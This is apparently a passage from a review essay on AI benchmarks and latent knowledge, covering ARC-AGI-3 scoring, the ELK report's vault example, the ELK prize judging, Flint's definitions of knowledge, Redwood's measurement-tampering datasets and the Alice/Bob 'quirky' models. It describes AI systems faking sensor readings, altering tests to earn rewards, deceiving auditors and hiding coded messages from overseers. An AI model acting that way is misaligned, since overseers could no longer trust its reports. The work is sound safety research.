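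This kind of matching went wrong in the ImageNet remake, where the old and new pictures came from pools of different quality. The risk is smaller here as long as all three sets draw on a single pool of tasks, because a task that looks easy due to a few lucky testers is then as likely to end up in one set as in another.

The matched sets resemble the result Cronbach hoped for in his duplicate-construction experiment, but one team wrote all the tasks and then adjusted the sets to agree. The agreement between the sets therefore isn't evidence that a second team could write equivalent tasks from the published rules.

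Human testing made task selection more systematic, but it did not measure generalisation difficulty in Chollet's sense. A task that people find hard may be easy for a model trained on thousands like it. The winners of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the static puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

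The foundation set up a small game studio to make the games. Developers again had to work from a list of permitted priors, and each game had to be new. To check for novelty, the team compared games in pairs. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their two separate solutions combined.

This test is the closest the builders came to using the mathematics of program length, but it is lenient. If two games each need a 200-line solution, they fail only if a single program of 200 lines or fewer solves both. Two such games that shared half their code would need a joint program of about 300 lines, so they would pass. The test can also miss overlap if the team fails to find a short joint program that exists.

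The foundation also stopped matching its public and private sets, because when the tasks are alike, a company can train on imitations of the public ones and do well on both. *ARC-AGI-3* has 25 public games and 110 private ones, the latter split evenly between a semi-private and a fully private set. The private games are harder, and their mechanics are deliberately different. The drawback is that a score on the public games no longer predicts a score on the private ones.

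Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

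The score compares the number of actions that a model takes with a human baseline. For each level it is

min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the number taken by the middle performer among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more in a game's total. The score measures something close to Chollet's E, the experience a system needs, and unlike his formula it can be computed. It doesn't measure priors or generalisation difficulty. The model can reason for as long as it likes between actions without losing points.

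The paper leaves some details of the scoring unclear. The text gives 115% as the highest possible score for a level, but the printed formula squares 1.15 and so allows about 132%. The formula is written for five levels per game, while the design rules require at least six. Another team would need the foundation's code to settle these points.

At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

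### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model keeps between requests.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry notes forward and has to decide what to put in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

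| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large at a single setting. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. Without it, scores vary widely, and Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with a little. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

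OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July, having found that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. A footnote disclosed that OpenAI had used its own harness and said that the two settings it changed were meant to match real-world use and did not specifically target the test. But the results table placed this score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%,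 which is still a very large gain.

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on this model as the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had surpassed human efficiency by the test's own measure, but declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

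This is a question of construct validity, and the objection predates Astra's results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warned that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A definition that covers a whole scope of tasks can't by itself show that 55 games represent that scope.

### Whether Chollet's formula could choose between the scores

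Even if someone could compute Chollet's formula, they would first have to decide which system to apply it to. Astra with written notes and Astra with its reasoning preserved are different systems. The formula would give a separate value for each, but it provides no way to determine which one should be called "Astra".

The formal set-up gives some support to the higher score. Chollet's intelligent system has an internal state that it updates after every response, so memory is part of what he wanted to measure. The human testers also remembered what they had just been thinking. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning could therefore understate how efficiently the model learns.

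ARC Prize says it keeps the Standard harness because the shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The first reason is strong if the aim is to rank models. The second is a judgement that Chollet's formula doesn't imply.

The formula would be more useful for judging harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. In early tests, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a sign that strategies built around familiar games don't carry over to new ones. In Chollet's terms, such strategies increase P, so the combined system gets less credit for the points they add. A general method for remembering a conversation contains little information about any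 particular game, so it should add much less to P.

A company can reasonably use Astra's 99.9% score to judge what the model can do in a product that preserves its reasoning, but a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% has to use Astra's 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* identifies the two harnesses. These labels matter for other companies' models too, since TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from the chip maker Nvidia.

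Neither of Astra's scores accounts for how much its training had taught it about games of this kind. OpenAI's assurance that it did not target the test covers the two harness settings, not the training data. If the training data included many similar games, P would be higher under both harnesses, and both scores would overstate Astra's intelligence by Chollet's definition.

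## Latent knowledge as first described, without a definition

Chollet wrote a formula for intelligence but couldn't compute it when he built his test. Research on latent knowledge, the information that a model seems to have but may not report, began without a formula. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report this information even when the person asking can't check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* at the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. They admitted that they had no formal definition of knowledge and argued that they could do useful work without one.

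### The vault and the two reporters

The problem starts from a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in a camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

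Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge a sequence only by its video. If a sequence swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds a false picture to the camera, the video looks as good as one in which the diamond is safe. Extra cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

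They wanted to question the predictor instead, so they added a reporter, a further part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Human trainers can supply reliable answers only for scenes simple enough for them to follow, and they have to hope that the reporter will also answer honestly about the rest.

To show how this could fail, the report imagines that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The humans' net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two very different reporters could then come out of the same training:

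- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. It finds the points that contain the diamond and answers according to whether they are on the pedestal.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The table shows their answers to the question about the pedestal in four cases. The first and last cases follow two examples in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

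| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Trainers' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photo over the lens, then takes the diamond | A hand taping up a photo | No | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes | None |

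Here the training loss is the share of labelled questions that a reporter gets wrong. Both reporters have a loss of zero on the first three cases, so training does not favour either one. They differ only in the fourth, where the tampering leaves no visible trace.

Adding the fourth case to the training data would favour the human simulator if the label came from someone watching the video. That person would answer "Yes", so the direct translator's loss would rise to one quarter while the human simulator's stayed at zero. A correct label would have the opposite effect, but nobody who relies on the video can supply it. More items labelled this way wouldn't help either, because the human simulator gives whatever answer the labellers would give. Similarly, a model could score full marks on the annotators' list of primes by learning to include 91.

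### What stands in for a definition

An appendix to the report states the problem partly in symbols, starting with a model, a loss and a training procedure. A solution has to supply a modified model that can also answer questions, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The new model has to run about as fast as the old one and do its original job about as well. Researchers could measure all of this once they agreed on what counts as "similar". The report gives no way to measure the last requirement, which is that the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

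It relies first on the intuition that if the predictor is right that the camera will still show a diamond after a complicated hack, it must in some sense have worked out that the hack will happen. But a correct prediction is not always good evidence of this. If the camera shows a diamond in 99% of videos, a crude model that always predicts a diamond will also be right when the picture is fake, without having worked out anything about a thief.

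The appendix goes some way towards excluding the crude model. It lists seven features that together strongly suggest that a model knows a fact. Four of them concern the question and the model's grasp of language: the question is about something definite in the world, the two competing answers are very different, people roughly understand how the fact affects what they observe, and the model understands how people use the relevant words. The other three connect the fact to the model's computation:

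- The fact matters to the model's original task, so the best output would be different if the fact were different.
- Something in the model's computation reliably varies with the fact, and the model has a lower loss because of it.
- In the case at hand, this part of the computation makes the model's output better than it would be if the fact were otherwise.

The crude model fails the second of these tests, because nothing inside it varies with whether a thief has come. Christiano and colleagues don't present the list as a definition. They say that a model might know something without having all seven features, and that they can imagine a model that has all seven but intuitively doesn't know. They also have no way of testing an arbitrary model for these features. Until someone solves the problem, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment."

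"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also makes the judgement easier by limiting the questions, a restriction it calls narrow elicitation. The question must already mean something to the person asking, and the right answer must be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7". Even if tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice, a reporter may still say the number was random, because people have no detailed account of such choices for the machines to contradict. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris", it would be plainly wrong to say he remembered it from school.

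Some questions fall outside the restriction because the human concept they rely on is too poor. If people believe that bad air called miasma causes flu and the model knows about viruses, there may be no clear answer to whether miasma was present at a party where ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues would not count such a case as proof that a method fails.

They argue that the narrow version may be enough for safety, even if it seems to avoid the hard part. People mainly need to know whether they are safe or only appear safe on camera, and they can leave harder questions about what they want to their future selves. If it became unclear whether people were alive and healthy, something would already have gone wrong. The argument assumes, as the report acknowledges, that AI systems can keep people safe while those people take their time to decide.

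### The builder and the breaker

The group's research method is a game between two roles. A builder proposes a training method for the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world in which that training produces a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. The builder can object that the world is inconsistent or that training would produce the honest reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new training method. Since the breaker can use any consistent world, however unlikely, a training method has to work in the worst case.

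In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator then writes the labels, since someone who has just exploited a weakness in the camera's software knows about it even if the watchers don't. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a human who checks for every weakness a person could think of. This reporter matches all of the operator's labels but fails when the AI system uses a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

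Another proposal adds a penalty for complexity to the loss that training minimises. Both reporters have a loss of zero before the penalty, so training selects the simpler one. That might well be the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, while the human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think. But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, and the dictionary can grow with the predictor. The breaker therefore imagines a predictor so large and strange that the dictionary is longer than the human model.

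The builder can also penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation to answer. The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the final video, so an honest reporter should be able to answer earlier. The breaker replies with a case in which a robber first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point it is uncertain whether the diamond will be stolen, but already certain that people will believe it is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict their belief will say the diamond is safe.

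Christiano and colleagues work this way partly because they fear that a method that works on today's models could fail soon after models surpass people, with little warning and little time to find another. They can also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. They leave knowledge undefined because, they argue, every method so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knows, so a precise definition would not change any result. They compare an informal counterexample to an informal proof that a mathematician expects someone could write out in full.

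The argument is convincing for counterexamples on paper, partly because the breaker invents the predictor. The breaker can stipulate that the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location and uses it to predict the video, so there is little doubt that the predictor knows where the diamond is. With a real neural network, researchers have to find out what the network represents instead of stipulating it. The method is also better at rejecting proposals than at accepting them, because one clear failure defeats a proposal, while finding no failure may only mean that the breaker has run out of ideas.

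### How the judges awarded the prizes

In early 2022, Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* opened the game to the public, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for training methods. It listed the features of the counterexamples so far, such as a predictor of unlimited size and a human simulator that takes little compute to run. An entry could qualify without solving the problem, but it had to handle a world with all of these features, or show that they could not occur together, so that the breaker would need to specify something new.

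The contest drew 197 proposals. The judges awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which was for an idea that was new to the group and either looked especially promising or required another new idea to defeat it.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that training penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Suppose that a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. The predictor's state barely changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, and the direct translator gives much the same answers about both, but the human simulator suddenly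 switches to saying that the diamond is there. To defeat this proposal, the judges had to imagine a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely change the predictor's state but completely change what it represents, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

Other proposals rewarded the reporter when a second AI found its answers useful, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. In the simplest versions, a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. The judges thought this kind of channel would almost always be available, so these entries got only honourable mentions. Other entrants blocked this channel by limiting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in a consistent story about things the video leaves open.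 The judges considered this a substantial extra assumption and gave these entries prizes.

Whether an entry won a prize or an honourable mention depended on how much the breaker had to add, and the rules gave no way to measure that. Some entries let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read, and the counterexample to these had the same structure as an old one but wasn't technically the same. The Alignment Research Center called it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such entries should win. In most cases it didn't have to decide, because the entries contained other ideas that took more work to defeat. It also admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. According to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round covered 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them.

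None of these decisions depended on the meaning of "know", which supports the claim that the group could work without a definition at that stage. A second panel with the same list of counterexamples would probably have agreed that most of the proposals could fail, but it might easily have given the prizes to different people, because the list has no rule for when a counterexample counts as new.

### Four attempts at a physical definition

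Alex Flint, an independent researcher, had tried to define knowledge earlier in 2021. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asked what it means, in terms of physics, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. He wanted necessary and sufficient conditions that didn't assume which parts of the system were agents or computers. He was partly motivated by the same worry about hidden knowledge. If an AI system might be deceiving people, they can't find out what it knows by asking it, so they need a definition they can apply to its internals.

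His first candidate was resemblance, meaning that a region gains knowledge if it comes to look more like its surroundings, as a ship's chart comes to look like the coast. But a computer can store the same chart as a pattern of charges in its memory, which looks nothing like a coast.

The second candidate, mutual information, doesn't depend on looks. It measures how much we learn about one thing by examining another:

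I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions we would need to identify a state if we chose the questions as well as possible. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places in a shipping container, and a computer with a camera finds it and records the place. The object's position has an entropy of 3 bits, the record has 3 bits, and the two together have only 3 bits, because each determines the other. The mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits, however the computer encodes the position.

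But light from the object also strikes the computer's metal case and disturbs its atoms in ways that depend on where the object is. The case could have as much mutual information with the object as the computer's memory does. By the same reasoning, a rock in orbit picks up vast amounts of information about human affairs from light reflected by the Earth. Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

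To exclude rocks, he next required a digital abstraction layer, which is a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next. A computer's zeros and ones are an example, since we can follow a program without tracking every electron. Only information at this level would count. But by this measure, a video camera that records everything gains more knowledge than a person who forgets the details but understands what happened.

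His fourth candidate deals with the camera by looking at action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) proposed suddenly moving a system into a new environment and comparing its performance with how it would have done if it had started there. The worse it does by comparison, the more it had learned about the old environment. Suppose a go-kart uses a camera to plan for a right-hand bend. If someone swapped the bend for a left-hand one at the last moment, the go-kart might take 14 seconds to get round instead of its usual 10. A go-kart that just drives until it hits a wall and then corrects its course might take 20 seconds either way, so it had learned nothing about the bend. Adding a recorder that stores all its sensor data would not change this result, because the go-kart doesn't use the recording.

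The counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate chart but before anyone uses it. The chart never affects an action, so by the fourth definition no knowledge built up on board, yet anyone who had visited the ship would have said that it did. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner suggested that the reason we call the chart knowledge is that we expect someone to be able to read charts. A definition based on this would have to describe the possible readers as well as the chart, but Flint had hoped to avoid assuming any agents.

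### Mutual information at a fixed level of description

One reader of the series thought that Flint had given up on mutual information too soon. In this reader's view, mutual information is the right definition of knowledge if we first choose a level of description. A rock described atom by atom contains a record of human affairs, but a description of only its composition and visible cracks leaves that record out. The supposed counterexamples are then cases of knowledge, and they seem absurd only because we usually think of rocks at the coarser level.

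Flint accepted that the information was there but said he needed something narrower. He was looking for information in a form that the machine could act on. For example, he wanted to be able to tell whether a robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, in which case he might switch it off. He would worry less if it had merely stored videos of people, although the videos might contain the raw material for the same understanding.

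The vault gives another reason to side with Flint. The predictor computes its internal state from its inputs, which are the first part of the video and the planned actions. If that computation involves no randomness, then by a basic theorem of information theory, the internal state has no more mutual information with the diamond's location than the inputs have. A file that stored the inputs would therefore score at least as well as the predictor. Choosing the level of the network's internal state does not remove this problem, because the predictor makes the information more usable, and mutual information does not measure usability.

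The seven features in the ELK report are closer to Flint's fourth definition, because they require the model to use the fact to reduce its loss. They also have a similar gap, since a predictor might work out that a guard has taken a bribe but never need this to predict the video. The fact would then be like the chart on the sunken ship. Christiano and colleagues avoid the counterexample by not claiming that the features are necessary, so deciding whether the predictor "knew" about the bribe would still require judgement.

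## Test sets for latent knowledge built by recipe

To test whether a method finds latent knowledge, researchers need cases where they already have the right answer. Two groups built such test sets in 2023 without a formal criterion for what a model knows. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the diamond in the vault example into short computer programs and added three other tasks. A team led from EleutherAI, which studies and releases open language models, trained models to answer correctly for one named person and wrongly for another.

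### Real and fake positives

The Redwood paper, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), addresses one part of the ELK problem. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements at once so that they show a good result that hasn't happened. For example, an AI system that earns rewards when its code passes tests might alter the tests.

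Each item in the datasets has a ground-truth label, several yes-or-no measurements and a text that describes a situation. An item whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the good outcome happened. If it didn't, the item is a fake positive, like the vault whose hacked camera still shows a diamond.

The items are split into a trusted set and an untrusted set. The trusted set represents cases simple enough for people to follow, and its measurements always agree with the ground truth. The untrusted set is harder and includes fake positives. A detection method can train on the untrusted texts and measurements but not on their ground-truth labels.

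A method has to turn a language model that predicts the measurements into a classifier that scores real positives higher than fake ones. It is evaluated by AUROC, computed only on positives. A method that only learns whether all the measurements will be positive makes no mistakes on the trusted set but is useless on this test. It resembles the human simulator, which agreed with every label the vault's trainers could supply.

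### What fixes the label in each dataset

In the diamond dataset, the vault is a list in a Python program that starts with an object called Diamond. A generator fills in 105 handwritten templates to produce one to four actions by a protector and three to five by a robber. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements stay positive.

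The diamond counts as safe if and only if a Diamond object is in the list after both have acted. This criterion is formal, so anyone can check the label by running the code.

For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target. In some stories, the system plans to fool the company's auditor instead of earning the money. GPT-4 then predicted what the auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records, and these predictions are the measurements. For the ground truth, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the account would "actually (in truth)" contain enough money. They used GPT-4's answers instead of real outcomes to save costs.

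Every story ends before anyone carries out the plan. One published fake positive ends with the narrator saying that the plan's success or failure is yet to be told. The label is therefore GPT-4's judgement about an event that the story leaves open, and because the account is fictional, there is no real balance to check the label against. If a second team used another model and got different labels, it would have no independent way to tell which set was right.

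The third dataset, text properties, is more convoluted. Each item has a passage and a list of conditions that trigger revisions. For instance, if the passage has more than ten full stops, a language model adds expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The three measurements are whether the revised passage seems to have positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. The ground truth is whether the last condition on the list was met, but earlier conditions can trigger similar revisions, so all three measurements can be positive even when it wasn't. GPT-4 decides whether the condition was met, although a program could count full stops.

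In the fourth dataset, the task is to judge whether a short program is correct, and the measurements are the results of between five and ten tests. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, which makes it a fake positive. Programs can also pass SWE-bench's tests without being correct, but here the researchers tried to create such cases deliberately, using reference solutions. AI wrote most of the problems, and for these the researchers treated GPT-4's own program as the solution. The estimated error rate is below 5%, so some of the ground truth is probably wrong.

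### Results and unrealistic features

The most successful method overall relies on the traces that failed tampering leaves. If an intruder hacks one camera but not another, the two recordings disagree. The researchers trained a probe to recognise untrusted items whose measurements disagreed, then used it to look for tampering in items whose measurements were all positive. On the diamond programs, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 with a 350-million-parameter model.

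| Dataset | What makes an item trusted | Best methods compared with simple baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Only actions that can't cause tampering | Four methods much better |
| Generated stories | Simple English and a narrower range of plots | Three methods better, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | No revisions designed to imitate the measured properties | One method notably better |
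| Function correctness | Programs of at most four lines | No clear improvement |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how close the diamond results came to the best achievable performance. In their summary table, four methods nearly match a probe trained on the true labels, but in the main text they say that no method came close.

The detection methods may have done poorly on function correctness mainly because the model lacked the knowledge they were meant to find, namely whether a program is correct. The model predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements, and even training on the true labels gave poor results.

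Good results are also ambiguous, because the criterion for the label establishes whether the diamond is in the vault but not whether the model represents that fact. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and common words from the templates, with random letters. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than its understanding of Python. The researchers hoped that predicting the measurements would require the model to work out the ground truth first, but admitted that "no simple test" could confirm this.

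A method can also get a high score whether it detects diamonds or tampering. The researchers excluded vaults from the diamond validation set if the diamond was still there but tampering would have fooled at least one measurement had the diamond been missing. These made up half of the data they generated. A diamond detector should pass such vaults and a tampering detector should flag them, so without them the two can get the same score. The researchers accepted this because either kind of detector could be used to discourage tampering.

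They also changed the stories so that the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. This made their best method on that dataset fail. They think the probe had learned whether an overseer would notice tampering, rather than whether tampering had occurred.

They list many other ways in which the datasets are unrealistic:

- No AI system tampered with anything to earn a reward, and none tried to evade the detectors. The researchers call the datasets "toy versions" of measurement tampering.
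- The diamond dataset is the least realistic, and its templates may produce patterns that wouldn't occur elsewhere.
- The stories differ from real plans and may lack variety, and GPT-4 may predict the audits badly.
- The text-properties task is very artificial. A note in the appendix admits that the team had trouble explaining the reasoning behind its structure in person.
- In the function dataset, the model sees the tests that the program will face.
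- In the last two datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence behind, so the most promising idea for detecting it has little to work with.

Asking GPT-4 directly would also solve at least some of the tasks, since that is how the researchers got the labels. They trained smaller models because they expect direct questions to fail in the cases that matter most, where a model can work out more than people can. In those cases, the model's training text would include no examples of people answering such questions correctly.

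### Correct for Alice, wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) put the knowledge into the model by training it further on true-or-false questions whose prompts contained the name Alice or Bob. The model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. They did this for 12 datasets and eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

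Bob's mistakes follow rules. In the addition dataset, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 234 + 112 = 346 and accepts 446. He decides whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by checking whether it is in the eastern one. When asked who wrote a book, he checks only the author's first name. For sentence pairs from SNLI, he looks for words such as "no" and "never" in the hypothesis, a rule taken from the annotation artefacts that Gururangan and colleagues had found in that dataset.

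The ground truth comes from a formal criterion for arithmetic, from databases for cities and books, and from crowdworkers' majority votes for SNLI. A test of latent knowledge also requires that the model know the answer. The quirky models meet this requirement by construction, because they were trained to answer correctly in Alice's contexts. The researchers count what the models learned from this training as knowledge that the models still have when they answer as Bob.

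One result supports that assumption. The researchers trained probes on the true labels, and on held-out questions the average AUROC was 0.867 in Alice's contexts and 0.862 in Bob's, so someone who already has the correct labels can read the answers from Bob's activations almost as well as from Alice's. Reading them without any labels from Bob's contexts is harder.

### The three main results

A probe can fit Alice's answers by detecting either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to say. The two are nearly always the same in Alice's contexts.

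To separate the two possibilities, the researchers trained probes on Alice's examples and applied them to Bob's. The best method used logistic regression to fit a classifier to contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question with opposite answers attached. It recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, while the other six methods recovered between 66% and 85%.

The choice of layer affected this result. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the true answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's. The researchers therefore chose the layer by a rule that requires no labels from Bob. They took the earliest layer whose AUROC on ordinary test examples was at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. If the best layer scored 0.90, for instance, this would be the first layer to reach 0.88.

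The second result comes from a harder test, in which the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but have to trust it on difficult ones. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, and the others between 54% and 72%. These averages exclude one of the 12 datasets, on city populations, because all its easy questions have the same answer and there was nothing for a probe to learn.

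For the third result, the researchers tried to detect when not to trust a model, without working out the correct answer. They fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example lay from it. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, although the researchers had fitted the detector without any examples containing Bob.

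But the score rewarded the detector for flagging Bob's context, even on questions that Bob gets right. The detector was nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the model behaved very differently for the two names. It was weaker on capital cities, authors and SciQ (a set of science questions), where the model had learned Bob's mistakes less well. On SciQ the best detectors reached only 0.83. If the detector had responded only to the name, it should have done about equally well on every dataset.

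### Performance gap recovered

The 89% and 75% figures are not shares of questions answered correctly. Performance gap recovered (PGR) places a probe's AUROC between a floor and a ceiling:

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the true labels in Alice's contexts. The floor is the AUROC, scored against the true labels, of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. A PGR of 0 means using the probe is no better than relying on Bob's answers, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as relying on Alice's.

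In the easy-to-hard test, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87, a gap of 0.34. Recovering 75% of it gives an AUROC of

0.53 + 0.75 × 0.34 = 0.785

or about 0.79. If we pick one true and one false statement at random, the probe will give the true one a higher score about 79% of the time.

The same PGR can mean very different performance across datasets. In the squaring dataset, Bob's answers are often the reverse of the truth, so the floor is an AUROC of 0.26 and the ceiling is 0.82. A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and therefore a PGR of (0.5 − 0.26)/(0.82 − 0.26), or 43%. The best method overall had a PGR of 75% here too, but its AUROC was only 0.68.

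When the floor and the ceiling nearly coincide, the formula stops being useful. In the authors dataset, both round to 0.64, and contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for truth without labels, has a PGR of −14.59. Suppose that the exact floor was 0.640, the ceiling 0.644 and the probe's AUROC 0.582. Then

PGR = (0.582 − 0.640) / (0.644 − 0.640) = −0.058 / 0.004 = −14.5

The probe is only 0.058 less accurate than the floor, but dividing by the 0.004 gap between ceiling and floor gives a PGR of −14.5. The gap is so small because training failed to make Bob much less accurate than Alice on this dataset. If chance had lowered the measured ceiling to 0.638, the same probe would have had a PGR of +29.

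Mallen and colleagues deal with this by averaging the AUROCs across models and datasets before applying the formula. For the best method, this gives the published PGR of 75%. A plain average of the 11 datasets' PGRs would be about 27%, because the PGR is −2.76 on the authors dataset and −1.03 on capital cities. Averaging the AUROCs first is more sensible, but a team that had only the formula could easily average the PGRs instead and report a much worse result from the same data.

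### Changing the recipe for the quirky models

The team released its models, data and code, and tested two changes to the recipe. In the main experiments, every question in a dataset has the same wording. When the researchers trained a version of one model, Mistral 7B, on ten or more different wordings, the best method's PGR fell only from 87% to 83%, while that of contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to −1%. A second team that varied the wording could therefore confirm the conclusion about the best method but reverse the one about contrast-consistent search, even though Alice's and Bob's beliefs were the same.

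The other change was to let training adjust all of a model's weights. The main experiments used a technique that makes only small, restricted adjustments to them. With full training, the best method's PGR fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over seven of the eight base models. This drop is modest, but a company is unlikely to restrict its training to suit a probe.

### Whether training has to supply the knowledge

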